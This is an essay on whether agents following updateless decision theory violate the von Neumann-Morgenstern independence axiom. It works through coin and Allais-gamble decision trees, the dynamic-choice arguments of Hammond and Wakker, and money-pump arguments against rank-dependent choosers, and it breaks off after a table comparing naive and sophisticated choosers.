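# Updateless decision theory and the independence axiom

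## The axiom, and the difference between choosing a policy and choosing an action

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is that the agent should maximise expected utility. To do this, it gives every possible outcome a number, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers usually defend this answer by deriving it from a few conditions on preference, which go back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Of these conditions, the independence axiom draws most of the criticism. Roughly, it requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference after mixing both with the same third gamble.

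Wei Dai first set out updateless decision theory (UDT) on the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. In most theories of choice, an agent observes something, revises its probabilities, and then chooses the best action still open. An agent that follows UDT instead chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and then follows it.

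Writers disagree on whether an updateless agent violates the independence axiom. The researcher Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2022 that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". He said that every argument for utility he knew of assumed that an agent, after observing something, stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went the other way. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov (2026) takes up Garrabrant's remark and suggests that the agents most stable under reflection may be the ones that violate the axiom. A reader commented on the essay that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence at a single decision point, but that "it still obeys independence when choosing a policy". Judging between these views requires being precise about what the axiom compares.

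### Lotteries and the four axioms

An agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete outcomes. An outcome is complete if it describes everything about the world that the agent cares about, which is how Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Winning nothing might not be a complete outcome for someone who had a 99 per cent chance of winning something. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Risk*, points out that she may also feel frustration or regret, and if those feelings matter to her, they belong in the description.

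A lottery can be a prize in another lottery. If A and C are lotteries and p is a probability, then pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, in its modern form, has four axioms. By completeness, the agent can compare any two lotteries: it prefers one of them or is indifferent. By transitivity, if it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C. Continuity excludes infinite gaps in value. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it finds exactly as good as B. The fourth axiom is independence. Writing ≻ for "the agent prefers", it requires that

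A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C,

for every lottery C and every p above 0 and up to 1. In words, the part that two lotteries have in common should make no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when, for some utility function u, it ranks every lottery L by the sum of L(o)u(o) over the outcomes o, where L(o) is the probability of o. (For lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs an extra assumption.) Some authors state stronger versions of independence than others, and Gustafsson notes that the usual proof needs only one direction of the "if and only if". The versions are equivalent for an agent that satisfies the other three axioms.

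Independence is the axiom that makes expected utility a probability-weighted sum. Take three outcomes, $0, $40 and $100, and an agent that prefers more money to less. By continuity, there is some chance of $100, with $0 otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as $40 for sure. Suppose that chance is 0.6. Now give the agent a lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.2, $40 with probability 0.5 and $0 with probability 0.3. Because independence holds in both directions, mixing preserves indifference as well as preference, so the agent can replace the $40 with the gamble it likes equally well. The 0.5 chance of $40 becomes an extra 0.3 chance of $100 and an extra 0.2 chance of $0, so the agent must find the original lottery exactly as good as a fifty-fifty chance of $100 or nothing.

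The same swap works on any lottery over these outcomes. Each one is as good as a single chance of $100, and the size of that chance is

P($100) + 0.6 × P($40).

Independence also implies that a larger chance of $100 is better, since two such gambles differ only in a portion of the probability, where one pays $100 and the other pays nothing. So the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utilities of 1 for $100, 0.6 for $40 and 0 for $0. This formula is linear in the probabilities, so moving a tenth of probability from $0 to $40 adds 0.06 whatever the rest of the lottery looks like. As Kendiukhov stresses, an agent that gave up independence and kept the other axioms would still have an orderly ranking, but the value of moving that tenth could then depend on the rest of the lottery.

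### How the axiom came to be stated, and Savage's version

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) made the independence axiom famous, but Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found no explicit statement of it in that book or its later editions. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first statements of it in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

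The 1944 proof was still correct, because von Neumann and Morgenstern had built the independence axiom into the objects they mixed. These objects were classes of lotteries that the agent finds equally good, rather than individual lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if exchanging one member of a class for another doesn't change the value of the mixture, which is what independence requires. Norman Dalkey saw this in 1949, and Edmond Malinvaud was the first to publish the explanation, in 1952.

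Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that the two parts of a mixture are mutually exclusive, and later writers used this to defend the axiom. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, because she can wear both. But someone who holds a lottery ticket over A and C will get only one of them, so it seems that C can't make A more valuable. Fishburn and Wakker report that this argument persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated before. A critic who wants to evaluate policies as wholes has to resist it.

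All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. Leonard Savage extended the idea to cases where they are not, with what he called the sure-thing principle. Instead of lotteries, he compared acts, which assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state should not influence the choice between them. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate the principle with two bets on a race between three horses. Both bets pay $3 if the first horse wins. One pays nothing if the second horse wins and $7 if the third wins, while the other pays $1 and $5 respectively. Someone who prefers the bet with the $7 prize should still prefer it if both bets pay $4 on the first horse instead of $3, because they still pay the same amount if that horse wins.

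On its own, the sure-thing principle is weaker than independence. With the usual assumptions about ordering and continuity, it implies that the agent ranks acts by adding up a value for each state, but those values need not be probabilities multiplied by a single utility function. A dollar could count for more if the first horse wins than if the second does. Independence does follow if the probabilities are known and the agent cares about an act only through the lottery it produces. Fishburn and Wakker argue for this by dividing the possibilities into equally likely events. Swapping the prizes of two such events does not change the lottery, so it cannot change how the agent ranks the act. The value functions for the events must therefore be the same apart from a constant, which makes the sum an expected utility and so implies independence.

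### One coin, two policies

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with a small decision tree. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent. On tails, the agent receives $100 and makes no choice. On heads, it chooses between $40 for sure and a ticket that pays $100 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing.

The agent has two policies, "take the cash if heads" and "take the ticket if heads". Each fixes what happens in every branch:

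| Policy | Heads, ticket would win (1/4) | Heads, ticket would lose (1/4) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash if heads | $40 | $40 | $100 |
| Ticket if heads | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Under the cash policy the agent faces an even chance of $40 or $100. Under the ticket policy it faces a 3/4 chance of $100 and a 1/4 chance of nothing. The step from the two-stage description to these single lotteries is called the reduction of compound lotteries. The agent multiplies the probabilities along each path, adds the results for paths that end in the same outcome, and ignores the number of stages. Schwarz lists reduction as a separate axiom alongside the other four. Other authors build it into the definition of a mixture.

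Ex ante evaluation ranks the two policies by these lotteries, before the agent has seen the coin. After-observation evaluation ranks the actions still open once the agent has seen it. By then the agent has updated, replacing each probability with the probability given what it has observed. If the coin lands heads, the tails branch drops to probability zero and the ticket branches rise from 1/4 to 1/2 each. The agent now chooses between $40 and an even chance of $100, and the $100 on the tails side no longer counts.

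An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it ranked best at the start. Its choices have separability if, at each decision point, they depend only on what can still happen. Economists often call separability "consequentialism", though it has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. The two properties together lead to the independence axiom, as the economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988, so anyone who rejects the axiom has to give up at least one of them. An agent that follows UDT is dynamically consistent by design, because its plan settles what it does, but its choices need not have separability.

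### The two parts of updateless decision theory

LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions has the highest expected utility under its prior beliefs. It contrasts this with two older rivals, causal and evidential decision theory, which pick the best action according to the agent's updated beliefs.

The definition contains two separate ideas, and the formal version makes the seam visible. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out two versions of Dai's proposal. In the earlier one the agent picks an output for the particular input it has received. In the later one, UDT1.1, which corresponds to choosing a policy, the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

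EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. M(f, E) is the probability that history E would occur if the agent were to implement f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The function M turns a policy into a lottery. Multiplying by U and adding up turns the lottery into a value. One could keep the first operation and replace the second.

Kendiukhov makes the same distinction in a comment on the essay, separating the problem of how an agent should value a probability distribution over outcomes from the problem of how it should work out which distribution an action leads to. Expected utility and its competitors are answers to the first problem, while causal, evidential and updateless decision theory are answers to the second. Kendiukhov holds that any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the other. This fits poorly with the essay's own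 use of Garrabrant, because if the two problems are that separate, an agent can adopt UDT without taking any position on independence.

With expected utility as the evaluation rule, UDT picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) U(w, π),

where w ranges over possible worlds, P(w) is the probability the agent gave to w at the start, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. Independence then holds over the lotteries that policies produce, and it holds by construction. The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p times that of A plus (1 − p) times that of C. When the agent compares this with pB + (1 − p)C, the term for C is the same on both sides and cancels.

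Most formal work on UDT keeps this rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), for example, studies several versions of the theory for agents that maximise expected utility. Dai was less committed to it. In a comment on Kendiukhov's essay, he recalls that his 2009 write-up used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, and that a note there called this a "temporary placeholder". He says the problem is still open as far as he knows.

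Under a different rule, the axiom can fail. Suppose an agent weights each extra dollar by the square of its chance of getting that dollar. This is a simple member of the rank-dependent family of rules, which Fishburn and Wakker trace to John Quiggin's 1982 work. If the agent is offered only a choice between $40 and the ticket, it values the cash at 40 and the ticket at (1/2)² × 100 = 25, so it prefers the cash. In the tree, the cash policy guarantees $40 and gives an even chance of $60 more, which the agent values at 40 + (1/2)² × 60 = 55. The ticket policy gives a 3/4 chance of $100, worth (3/4)² × 100 = 56.25 to the agent, so it prefers the ticket policy.

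This violates independence, where A is the $40, B is the ticket, C is the $100 on tails and p is 1/2. The agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The $100 on tails makes the agent more willing to take the risk on heads.

One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay argues that independence amounts to treating a nested lottery as equal to its reduced form. The agent with the squared weights treats the two as equal, since it uses only the final probabilities of $0, $40 and $100, but it still violates independence.

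The other claim concerns Fallenstein's 2012 argument in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, in which a genie chooses among giant lookup tables, each a complete plan for every situation. Kendiukhov grants that independence is very nearly trivial for such a planner and objects only to the picture of a planner outside time. This seems to grant too much, because the agent with the squared weights could also choose once from the same tables and still rank them in a way that breaks the axiom. Choosing among whole plans doesn't determine how to rank them, so a defender of independence has to argue for the evaluation rule separately.

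### When the two evaluations agree

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the cash whether it chooses a policy at the start or an action after heads. With the utilities from before, the cash policy is worth 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.8 and the ticket policy is worth 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75. After heads, the cash is worth 0.6 and the ticket 0.5. The margin of 0.05 at the start is the later margin of 0.1 multiplied by the probability of heads, so it would be the same whatever tails paid.

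An expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation the agent might make, and each term is the probability of that observation times the expected utility given that it occurs. If what the agent does after one observation changes only the term for that observation, the agent maximizes the sum by maximizing each term. Updating divides a term by the probability of its observation, which doesn't change how the actions rank, so choosing each action after updating gives the same policy as choosing the whole policy in advance. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a page of an online reference work, the two ways of choosing yield identical policies in normal problems but may yield different ones in some "Newcomblike" problems, where typically someone has predicted what the agent will do.

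A small change to the tree separates them. Suppose the person who pays out on tails can reliably predict the agent, and pays $100 if the agent would have taken the ticket on heads and $40 otherwise. This creates a cross-branch effect, where what the policy does after one observation changes the outcome in a branch where the agent observes something else. The cash policy now yields $40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, for an expected utility of 0.6, while the ticket policy is still worth 0.75. Before seeing the coin, the agent should therefore plan to take the ticket. Once it has seen heads and updated, the cash again looks better, at 0.6 against 0.5.

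An updateless agent takes the ticket without violating the independence axiom. The axiom applies to two mixtures that share the same C, and these policies do not share one, since tails pays $40 under the first and $100 under the second. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility throughout, but it gives up separability, so on heads it accepts a gamble worth less to it than the cash it could have taken. An observer who looks only at the heads branch might mistake this for what the agent with the squared weights did, which was to let an alternative that could no longer occur reverse its preference.

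An agent that turns down the cash on heads may be ranking lotteries in a way that violates independence, or its ranking may obey the axiom while it merely declines to judge each branch alone. Its behaviour in that branch does not show which. Even its choice between the two policies may not, because a violation of independence takes two comparisons, one between A and B alone and one between their mixtures with the same C. When someone accuses an updateless agent of breaking the axiom, or praises it for doing so, it therefore helps to write out the complete outcomes and the lottery that each policy produces, and then check whether the agent's ranking of those lotteries violates independence.

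## The Allais gambles played in two stages

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices between gambles that are still the best-known case against the independence axiom. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

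Most people take the certain million in the first choice, and many of the same people go for the $5 million in the second. A 1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing seems too much when a million is certain, and hardly worth noticing when one will probably get nothing anyway. But no assignment of utilities produces this pair of preferences. Someone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain million must have

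u($1M) > 0.89 u($1M) + 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0).

Going for the $5 million in the second choice requires

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives the same inequality the other way round.

Let A be $1 million for certain, and let B be a ticket that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. An 11 per cent chance of holding B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both of Allais's choices are therefore between 0.11A + 0.89C and 0.11B + 0.89C, where C is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires the agent's preference between A and B to determine both choices. Someone with the common preferences violates the axiom whichever she prefers, because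 her second choice is inconsistent with preferring A and her first is inconsistent with preferring B.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three ways to respond to the common Allais preferences. One can reject expected utility theory, insist that the preferences are irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. Buchak rejects expected utility theory.

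### The same gambles as one tree

The mixtures above can be played out in two stages. Wakker (1999), in *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, does this with a pack of 100 numbered cards, of which the first eleven are blue and the other 89 red. Someone draws a card and shows the agent its colour but not its number. On a red card the agent receives a fixed prize x and makes no choice. On a blue card it chooses between $1 million and the ticket, which pays $5 million if the number is 10 or lower and nothing if it is 11. (Wakker's own prizes are larger.)

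| Plan | Red card (89%) | Blue card, 1 to 10 (10%) | Blue card, 11 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: take the million if blue | x | $1M | $1M |
| Risky: take the ticket if blue | x | $5M | $0 |

When x is $1 million, the two plans produce the lotteries in Allais's first choice, and when x is $0, they produce the lotteries in his second.

What the agent would do on a blue card does not affect the red prize, so the tree has no cross-branch effect. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore makes the same decision before the draw as after it. If an agent's evaluations before and after the draw disagree in this tree, the cause must be the rule it uses to value lotteries.

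### A rule that fits the common preferences

Buchak's rule belongs to the rank-dependent family, like the squared weights in the coin example, but it works with utilities instead of dollars. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, set it out as follows. Order the outcomes of a lottery from the worst, with utility u₁, to the best, with utility uₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

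where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², and her utilities for the Allais prizes are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

If p is the probability that one draw from a lottery reaches a given level, p² is the probability that two independent draws both reach it. The rule therefore values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two draws.

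If x is $1 million, the safe plan guarantees a utility of 1. The risky plan gives a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. If x is nothing, the safe plan scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky plan scores 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. After the agent sees a blue card and updates, the million scores 1 and the ticket scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65.

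| When the agent evaluates | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, x = $1M | **1** | 0.9901 |
| Before the draw, x = $0 | 0.0121 | **0.02** |
| After a blue card, whatever x is | 1 | **1.65** |

Before the draw, the agent has exactly the preferences that Allais predicted. The risky plan always lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million by one percentage point. This reduces the score by 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100 to 99 per cent, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11 to 10 per cent. In both cases, the 10 per cent chance of the bigger prize adds 0.01.

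After a blue card the agent prefers the ticket. This agrees with its plan when x is nothing, and the scores before the draw are then the later scores multiplied by 0.11². But when x is $1 million, an agent that updates and looks only at what can still happen drops its best plan, even though that plan already allowed for everything the agent has since learned.

Thoma and Weisberg doubt that the rule explains the common preferences. Buchak's rule can change its verdict if several outcomes are lumped together, so she applies it only to complete outcomes. A million dollars isn't one, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With squared weights, the certain million then scored about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the agent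 would take the gamble. It would also choose the chance of $5 million in the second choice, as an expected utility maximiser with these utilities would. Raising p to other powers did not restore the common preferences. Halving the standard deviation and using a power of 2.05 did, but Thoma and Weisberg think that nobody could be so sure that bad luck won't use up the million. Buchak responded to them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

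The objection matters if the rule is meant to justify people's choices with real money. The argument about the axiom only requires that the rule rank some lotteries over complete outcomes in this way. One can suppose, as Thoma and Weisberg do in a footnote on a different gamble, that God makes the offer on the last day of the agent's life and gives prizes in heavenly units of utility.

### From the tree to the axiom

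The philosopher Arthur Burks argued in 1977 that an agent who behaves sensibly in trees of this kind must obey independence. According to Wakker, economists never noticed his work and learned of the argument only when Peter Hammond found it independently in 1988.

Wakker's version of the proof uses five situations. It applies to any three lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p between 0 and 1.

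1. The agent chooses between A and B.
2. The agent has just escaped a chance event that would have given it C with probability 1 − p, and it now chooses between A and B. Exactly the same things can still happen as in situation 1, so by separability it makes the same choice.
3. The chance event has not happened yet. The agent must announce now, with no chance to change its mind, whether it will take A or B if it gets to choose. By dynamic consistency, it announces what it would choose in situation 2.
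4. The agent chooses between two lotteries with two stages. Both give C with probability 1 − p. Otherwise one gives A and the other gives B. This is situation 3 in a different description, so the choice stays the same.
5. The agent chooses between the single-stage lotteries pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. By reduction these are equivalent to the lotteries in situation 4, so again the choice stays the same.

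An agent that satisfies the premises therefore prefers A to B if and only if it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C. Since A, B, C and p were arbitrary, this is the independence axiom. (When p is 1, the axiom is trivially true.) Wakker treats the step from situation 3 to situation 4 as a separate premise, context-independence, on which how someone comes to face a decision should not affect what they choose. Writers who give weight to regret, such as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, may have to reject this premise.

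Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates his own version, which needs only two trees. In the first tree, chance gives the agent either C or a choice between A and B. In the second, the agent chooses at the outset between a mixture of A with C and a mixture of B with C. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, and a condition that Hammond calls consequentialism requires the agent to end up with the same one in each. A further condition, consistency, requires the agent to act at any decision point as it would if the tree began there. Its choice in the first tree must therefore match the one it would make if simply offered A or B, and independence follows.

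Hammond's terms can mislead, since his "consistency" is separability and his "consequentialism" takes the place of dynamic consistency and reduction. He considers his consistency condition almost a tautology, because an agent at a decision point faces only the part of the tree ahead of it. If the agent cares about keeping an earlier resolution, Hammond would count keeping it among the consequences.

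Hammond applies his conditions to every finite tree and also derives completeness and transitivity from them. The conditions do not quite imply expected utility. An agent might rank gambles by the probability of the best outcome and break ties by the probability of the second-best. This agent satisfies independence, but no utility function represents its preferences, so Hammond adds a continuity condition to exclude it.

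Anyone who violates independence must change her choice somewhere between situations 1 and 5, and Wakker suggests using that point to identify which premise she rejects. He tried situations 1 and 5 on 26 people, mostly econometricians, with prizes of $10 million and $50 million and with C as nothing. Eighteen preferred a certain $10 million to a 10/11 chance of $50 million, but preferred a 10 per cent chance of $50 million to an 11 per cent chance of $10 million. (Wakker's sentence about the eighteen swaps the options, but the rest of the passage shows which they chose.) Five took the riskier option both times, three took the safer one both times, and nobody switched in the opposite direction. Wakker cites two experiments from 1998 that tested similar premises separately. In both, people violated dynamic consistency more often than the other premises.

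The agent with squared weights would not have been among the eighteen. When C is worth nothing, mixing multiplies both scores by the same number, so it can't reverse the agent's preference. The agent violates independence only when C is worth something, as in Allais's first choice.

### Giving up reduction or dynamic consistency

The economist Uzi Segal gave up reduction, arguing that people should distinguish a gamble with several stages from a gamble with one, even if the final probabilities are the same. An agent with squared weights could do this by working backwards through the tree. With x at $1 million, it would first value the blue branch at 1.65, the score of the ticket. It would then treat the risky plan as an 89 per cent chance of 1 and an 11 per cent chance of 1.65, which scores 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008. This is higher than the safe plan's score of 1, so the agent takes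 the ticket both before and after it sees the card.

The agent now satisfies separability and dynamic consistency, but it values the same probabilities differently depending on how it learns the outcome. If it learned the colour and the number together, the risky plan would score 0.9901 and the agent would take the million. Wakker points out that most writers who give up reduction are thinking of trees in which real time passes between the stages. A person who learns early that she has won can plan around it. Wakker's stages are a minute apart, which leaves nothing to plan, so this defence of giving up reduction doesn't apply to his cards.

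Edi Karni and Zvi Safra kept separability and gave up dynamic consistency. Allais had leaned the same way, since he distinguished choosing before an event from choosing after it. A naive chooser of this kind adopts the safe plan and then, on a blue card, takes the ticket. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it will take the ticket. When x is $1 million, it knows that it cannot carry out the safe plan, so it settles for the risky one and a score of 0.9901. If it had to choose before seeing the colour, it would take the million and score 1. It would therefore rather not see the card, even though looking is free. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, and also Wakker, pointed out that agents who give up dynamic consistency can become averse to free information in this way. Wakker's illustration is a doctor about to open an envelope with a test result. She says that if the result is positive,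 it is best to operate. A minute later she sees that it is positive and says that it is best not to operate.

### Giving up separability

Mark Machina and Edward McClennen kept dynamic consistency and reduction. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina argued that Hammond's case is circular. Someone whose preferences violate independence already thinks that the value of one part of a lottery depends on the other parts. Separability would require her to give up that view once the other parts can no longer happen, and she has no reason to do so. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote Machina's explanation that for such an agent a risk that came to nothing is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant.

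Machina's agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones and still counts the risks it has already run. If the card is blue and x is $1 million, the agent includes the 89 per cent chance it had of drawing a red card and receiving $1 million. It compares 1 with 0.9901, as it did before the draw, and takes the million.

McClennen called his alternative resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and then carries it out without being forced to. In the chapter *Connections* of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he presents this as a solution for agents whose evaluations of gambles don't fit expected utility. On a blue card his agent also takes the million, because that was its plan. Critics object that the agent may have to act against what it prefers at that point.

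An example from statistics shows most clearly what this approach gives up. Wakker argues that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing is a form of resolute choice. Suppose a researcher measures a quantity with variance 1 to test whether its mean is zero or higher. By convention, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of rejecting zero when it is true. If her instrument always works, she rejects zero when the measurement exceeds 1.65. Now suppose the instrument has an even chance of failing, in which case she rejects nothing. If she plans before switching it on, she can lower the threshold to 1.28, which gives her a 10 per cent chance of error if the instrument works and 5 per cent overall. The instrument works, and she reads 1.4. Under the plan this result is significant, but only because the instrument could have failed.

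Wakker thinks no practising statistician can believe this, and that in practice they look at the data before choosing a test. He sums up separability as "Don't believe in ghosts." If one premise has to be dropped, he finds it more natural to drop dynamic consistency. Before the draw, the agent still bears the risk of a red card, so it makes sense for that risk to influence its choice, but afterwards everyone knows that no red card was drawn. Epstein and Le Breton consider the same statistical practice and recommend dropping separability instead.

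Giving up separability also doesn't settle how much the other branches may affect the agent's choice. Gul and Lantto looked for weaker conditions that an agent like Machina's might accept. One of them applies to a commuter who finds two plans equally good and better than any other. Under one plan she drives if it rains and cycles if it is sunny, and under the other she takes the bus if it rains and walks if it is sunny. The condition says that a plan to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny must be just as good. She can then decide what to do in the rain without knowing what she would do in the sun.

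Gul and Lantto prove that this condition is equivalent to betweenness for an agent that has continuous preferences, acts on its ranking of whole plans, and prefers better odds of better prizes. Betweenness requires an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. It is weaker than independence, but the agent with squared weights still violates it. That agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 70.7 per cent chance of $5 million, since both score 1, but an even mixture of the two scores about 0.85. Someone who gives up separability but accepts Gul and Lantto's condition must therefore reject Buchak's rule, at least with these weights.

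### The updateless agent in the Allais tree

Since UDT gives up separability too, an updateless agent with squared weights takes the million on a blue card when x is $1 million, and it need not compare the 1 with the 1.65. The proof fails for this agent at the step from situation 1 to situation 2, because the agent takes the ticket when it simply chooses between A and B but takes the million when it faces the same choice after avoiding a red card.

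Hammond complained that decision theorists usually reduce a decision tree to a single choice of strategy, although real agents can change their minds later. UDT makes that single choice the standard for every later action, so the complaint has little force against an updateless agent. The result also fits the original scope of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which, as Etchart (2002) notes, concern choices that an agent makes before any uncertainty resolves.

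So Hammond's argument doesn't show that an updateless agent must satisfy independence. That doesn't mean the axiom is false or that an updateless agent should violate it. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility still satisfies the axiom. With the same utilities, it scores the risky plan at 1.09 and the safe plan at 1 when x is $1 million, and at 0.20 and 0.11 when x is nothing. The risky plan scores 0.09 higher in both cases, so the agent prefers it both times, as independence requires.

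In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov claims that the updating step is formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation that independence encodes. But the axiom only constrains how the agent ranks lotteries, and connecting that ranking to what the agent does after an observation requires further premises, such as separability.

Wei Dai made a similar point in an early online comment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. He said that independence implies dynamic consistency but dynamic consistency doesn't imply independence, so one could not derive expected utility theory by assuming dynamic consistency instead. The updateless agent with squared weights is an example of the missing implication, since it always carries out its plan and still has Allais's preferences. But independence implies dynamic consistency only if the agent keeps the same utilities after it observes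 something. An agent could maximise expected utility before the draw and then become more cautious after seeing a blue card. Its ranking of plans would satisfy independence, but it would still abandon the plan it ranked best.

A defender of independence could still try to show that the updateless agent with squared weights loses something by carrying out its plans.

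## Can a trader exploit an agent that breaks the axiom?

The best-known attempt to show such a loss describes a trader who takes money from the agent through a series of offers. Gustafsson says such an argument must show that the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew from the start which offers it would face. The agent's knowledge matters because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. For example, a dealer who knows that a painting is a forgery can take money from a perfectly rational buyer. The agent must also lose something it cares about, because Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in giving away money that one doesn't want.

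Gustafsson assumes that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. On this assumption, an agent's preferences could be irrational even in a world without traders.

### A fee for being left alone

In the card game where a red card pays $1 million, the agent with squared weights prefers, before the draw, the plan of keeping the million on a blue card (which scores 1) to the plan of taking the ticket (0.9901). But the ticket on its own scores 1.65. To price the offers, we assume that the agent's utility rises evenly from 0 at $0 to 1 at $1 million, then evenly to 2 at $5 million, and that it falls below $0 at the same rate as it rises over the first million. Giving up $5,000 out of $1 million then lowers its utility by 0.005.

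With these numbers, Gustafsson's money pump for independence runs as follows. The agent owns a contract that pays $1 million whatever card comes up.

1. Before the draw, the trader offers to go away for $5,000. If the agent pays, it gets $995,000 whatever the card and hears no more from her.
2. If the agent refuses and the card is red, it gets its $1 million.
3. If the agent refuses and the card is blue, the trader offers to swap the million for the ticket, at no charge.

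An agent that plans ahead starts by considering the last offer. On a blue card it would take the ticket, so refusing to pay at the start amounts to choosing the risky plan, which scores 0.9901. Paying scores 0.995, so the agent pays, and it would have paid anything up to $9,900. It has paid $5,000 to avoid an offer it could have declined, and refusing both offers would have given it the full $1 million on every card.

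The argument uses backward induction, working out the last choice first, but only at points the agent can reach without having acted irrationally. It also requires that a strict preference have some margin, so that a small enough fee won't reverse it. The most important premise here is separability, which lets the agent treat the choice on a blue card as a plain choice between the million and the ticket.

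This pump works on an agent with a full reversal, one that prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture of Y and C to the same mixture of X and C. An agent can also break the axiom by preferring X to Y while finding the two mixtures equally good. Gustafsson reduces this case to the first. If the trader attaches a fee to X that is too small to change the preference for X over Y, the mixture containing X becomes slightly worse, so the agent prefers the mixture containing Y and the trader can proceed as before. The reduction assumes transitivity and that making a possible prize worse makes the lottery worse. Gustafsson also assumes completeness, to exclude agents that cannot compare the two mixtures.

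### Three choosers and two traders

The agent that paid the trader was a sophisticated chooser. A naive chooser refuses to pay, because the best plan is to refuse both offers, but then takes the ticket if the card is blue. It ends up with the risky plan, which it ranked last of the three. But the trader has made no sure profit, because the ticket leaves the agent $4 million better off on ten of the hundred cards. Gustafsson's definition therefore doesn't count this as a money pump.

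Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* describes how a different trader can pump the naive chooser. The agent begins with $1 million on a red card and the ticket on a blue one. Before the draw, the trader charges $5,000 to replace the ticket with $1 million, and the agent accepts because 0.995 is better than 0.9901. If the card is blue, the trader charges another $5,000 to give the ticket back, and the agent accepts again. It ends up with what it started with, less $5,000 if the card is red or $10,000 if it is blue.

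The table gives what each chooser ends with and how the agent would have scored that result before the draw.

| Chooser | First trader (agent starts with $1M on every card, score 1) | Second trader (agent starts with $1M on red and the ticket on blue, score 0.9901) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses to pay, then takes the ticket if blue: 0.9901 | Pays, then pays again if blue: 0.985 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $5,000 to be left alone: 0.995 | Refuses to pay: 0.9901 |
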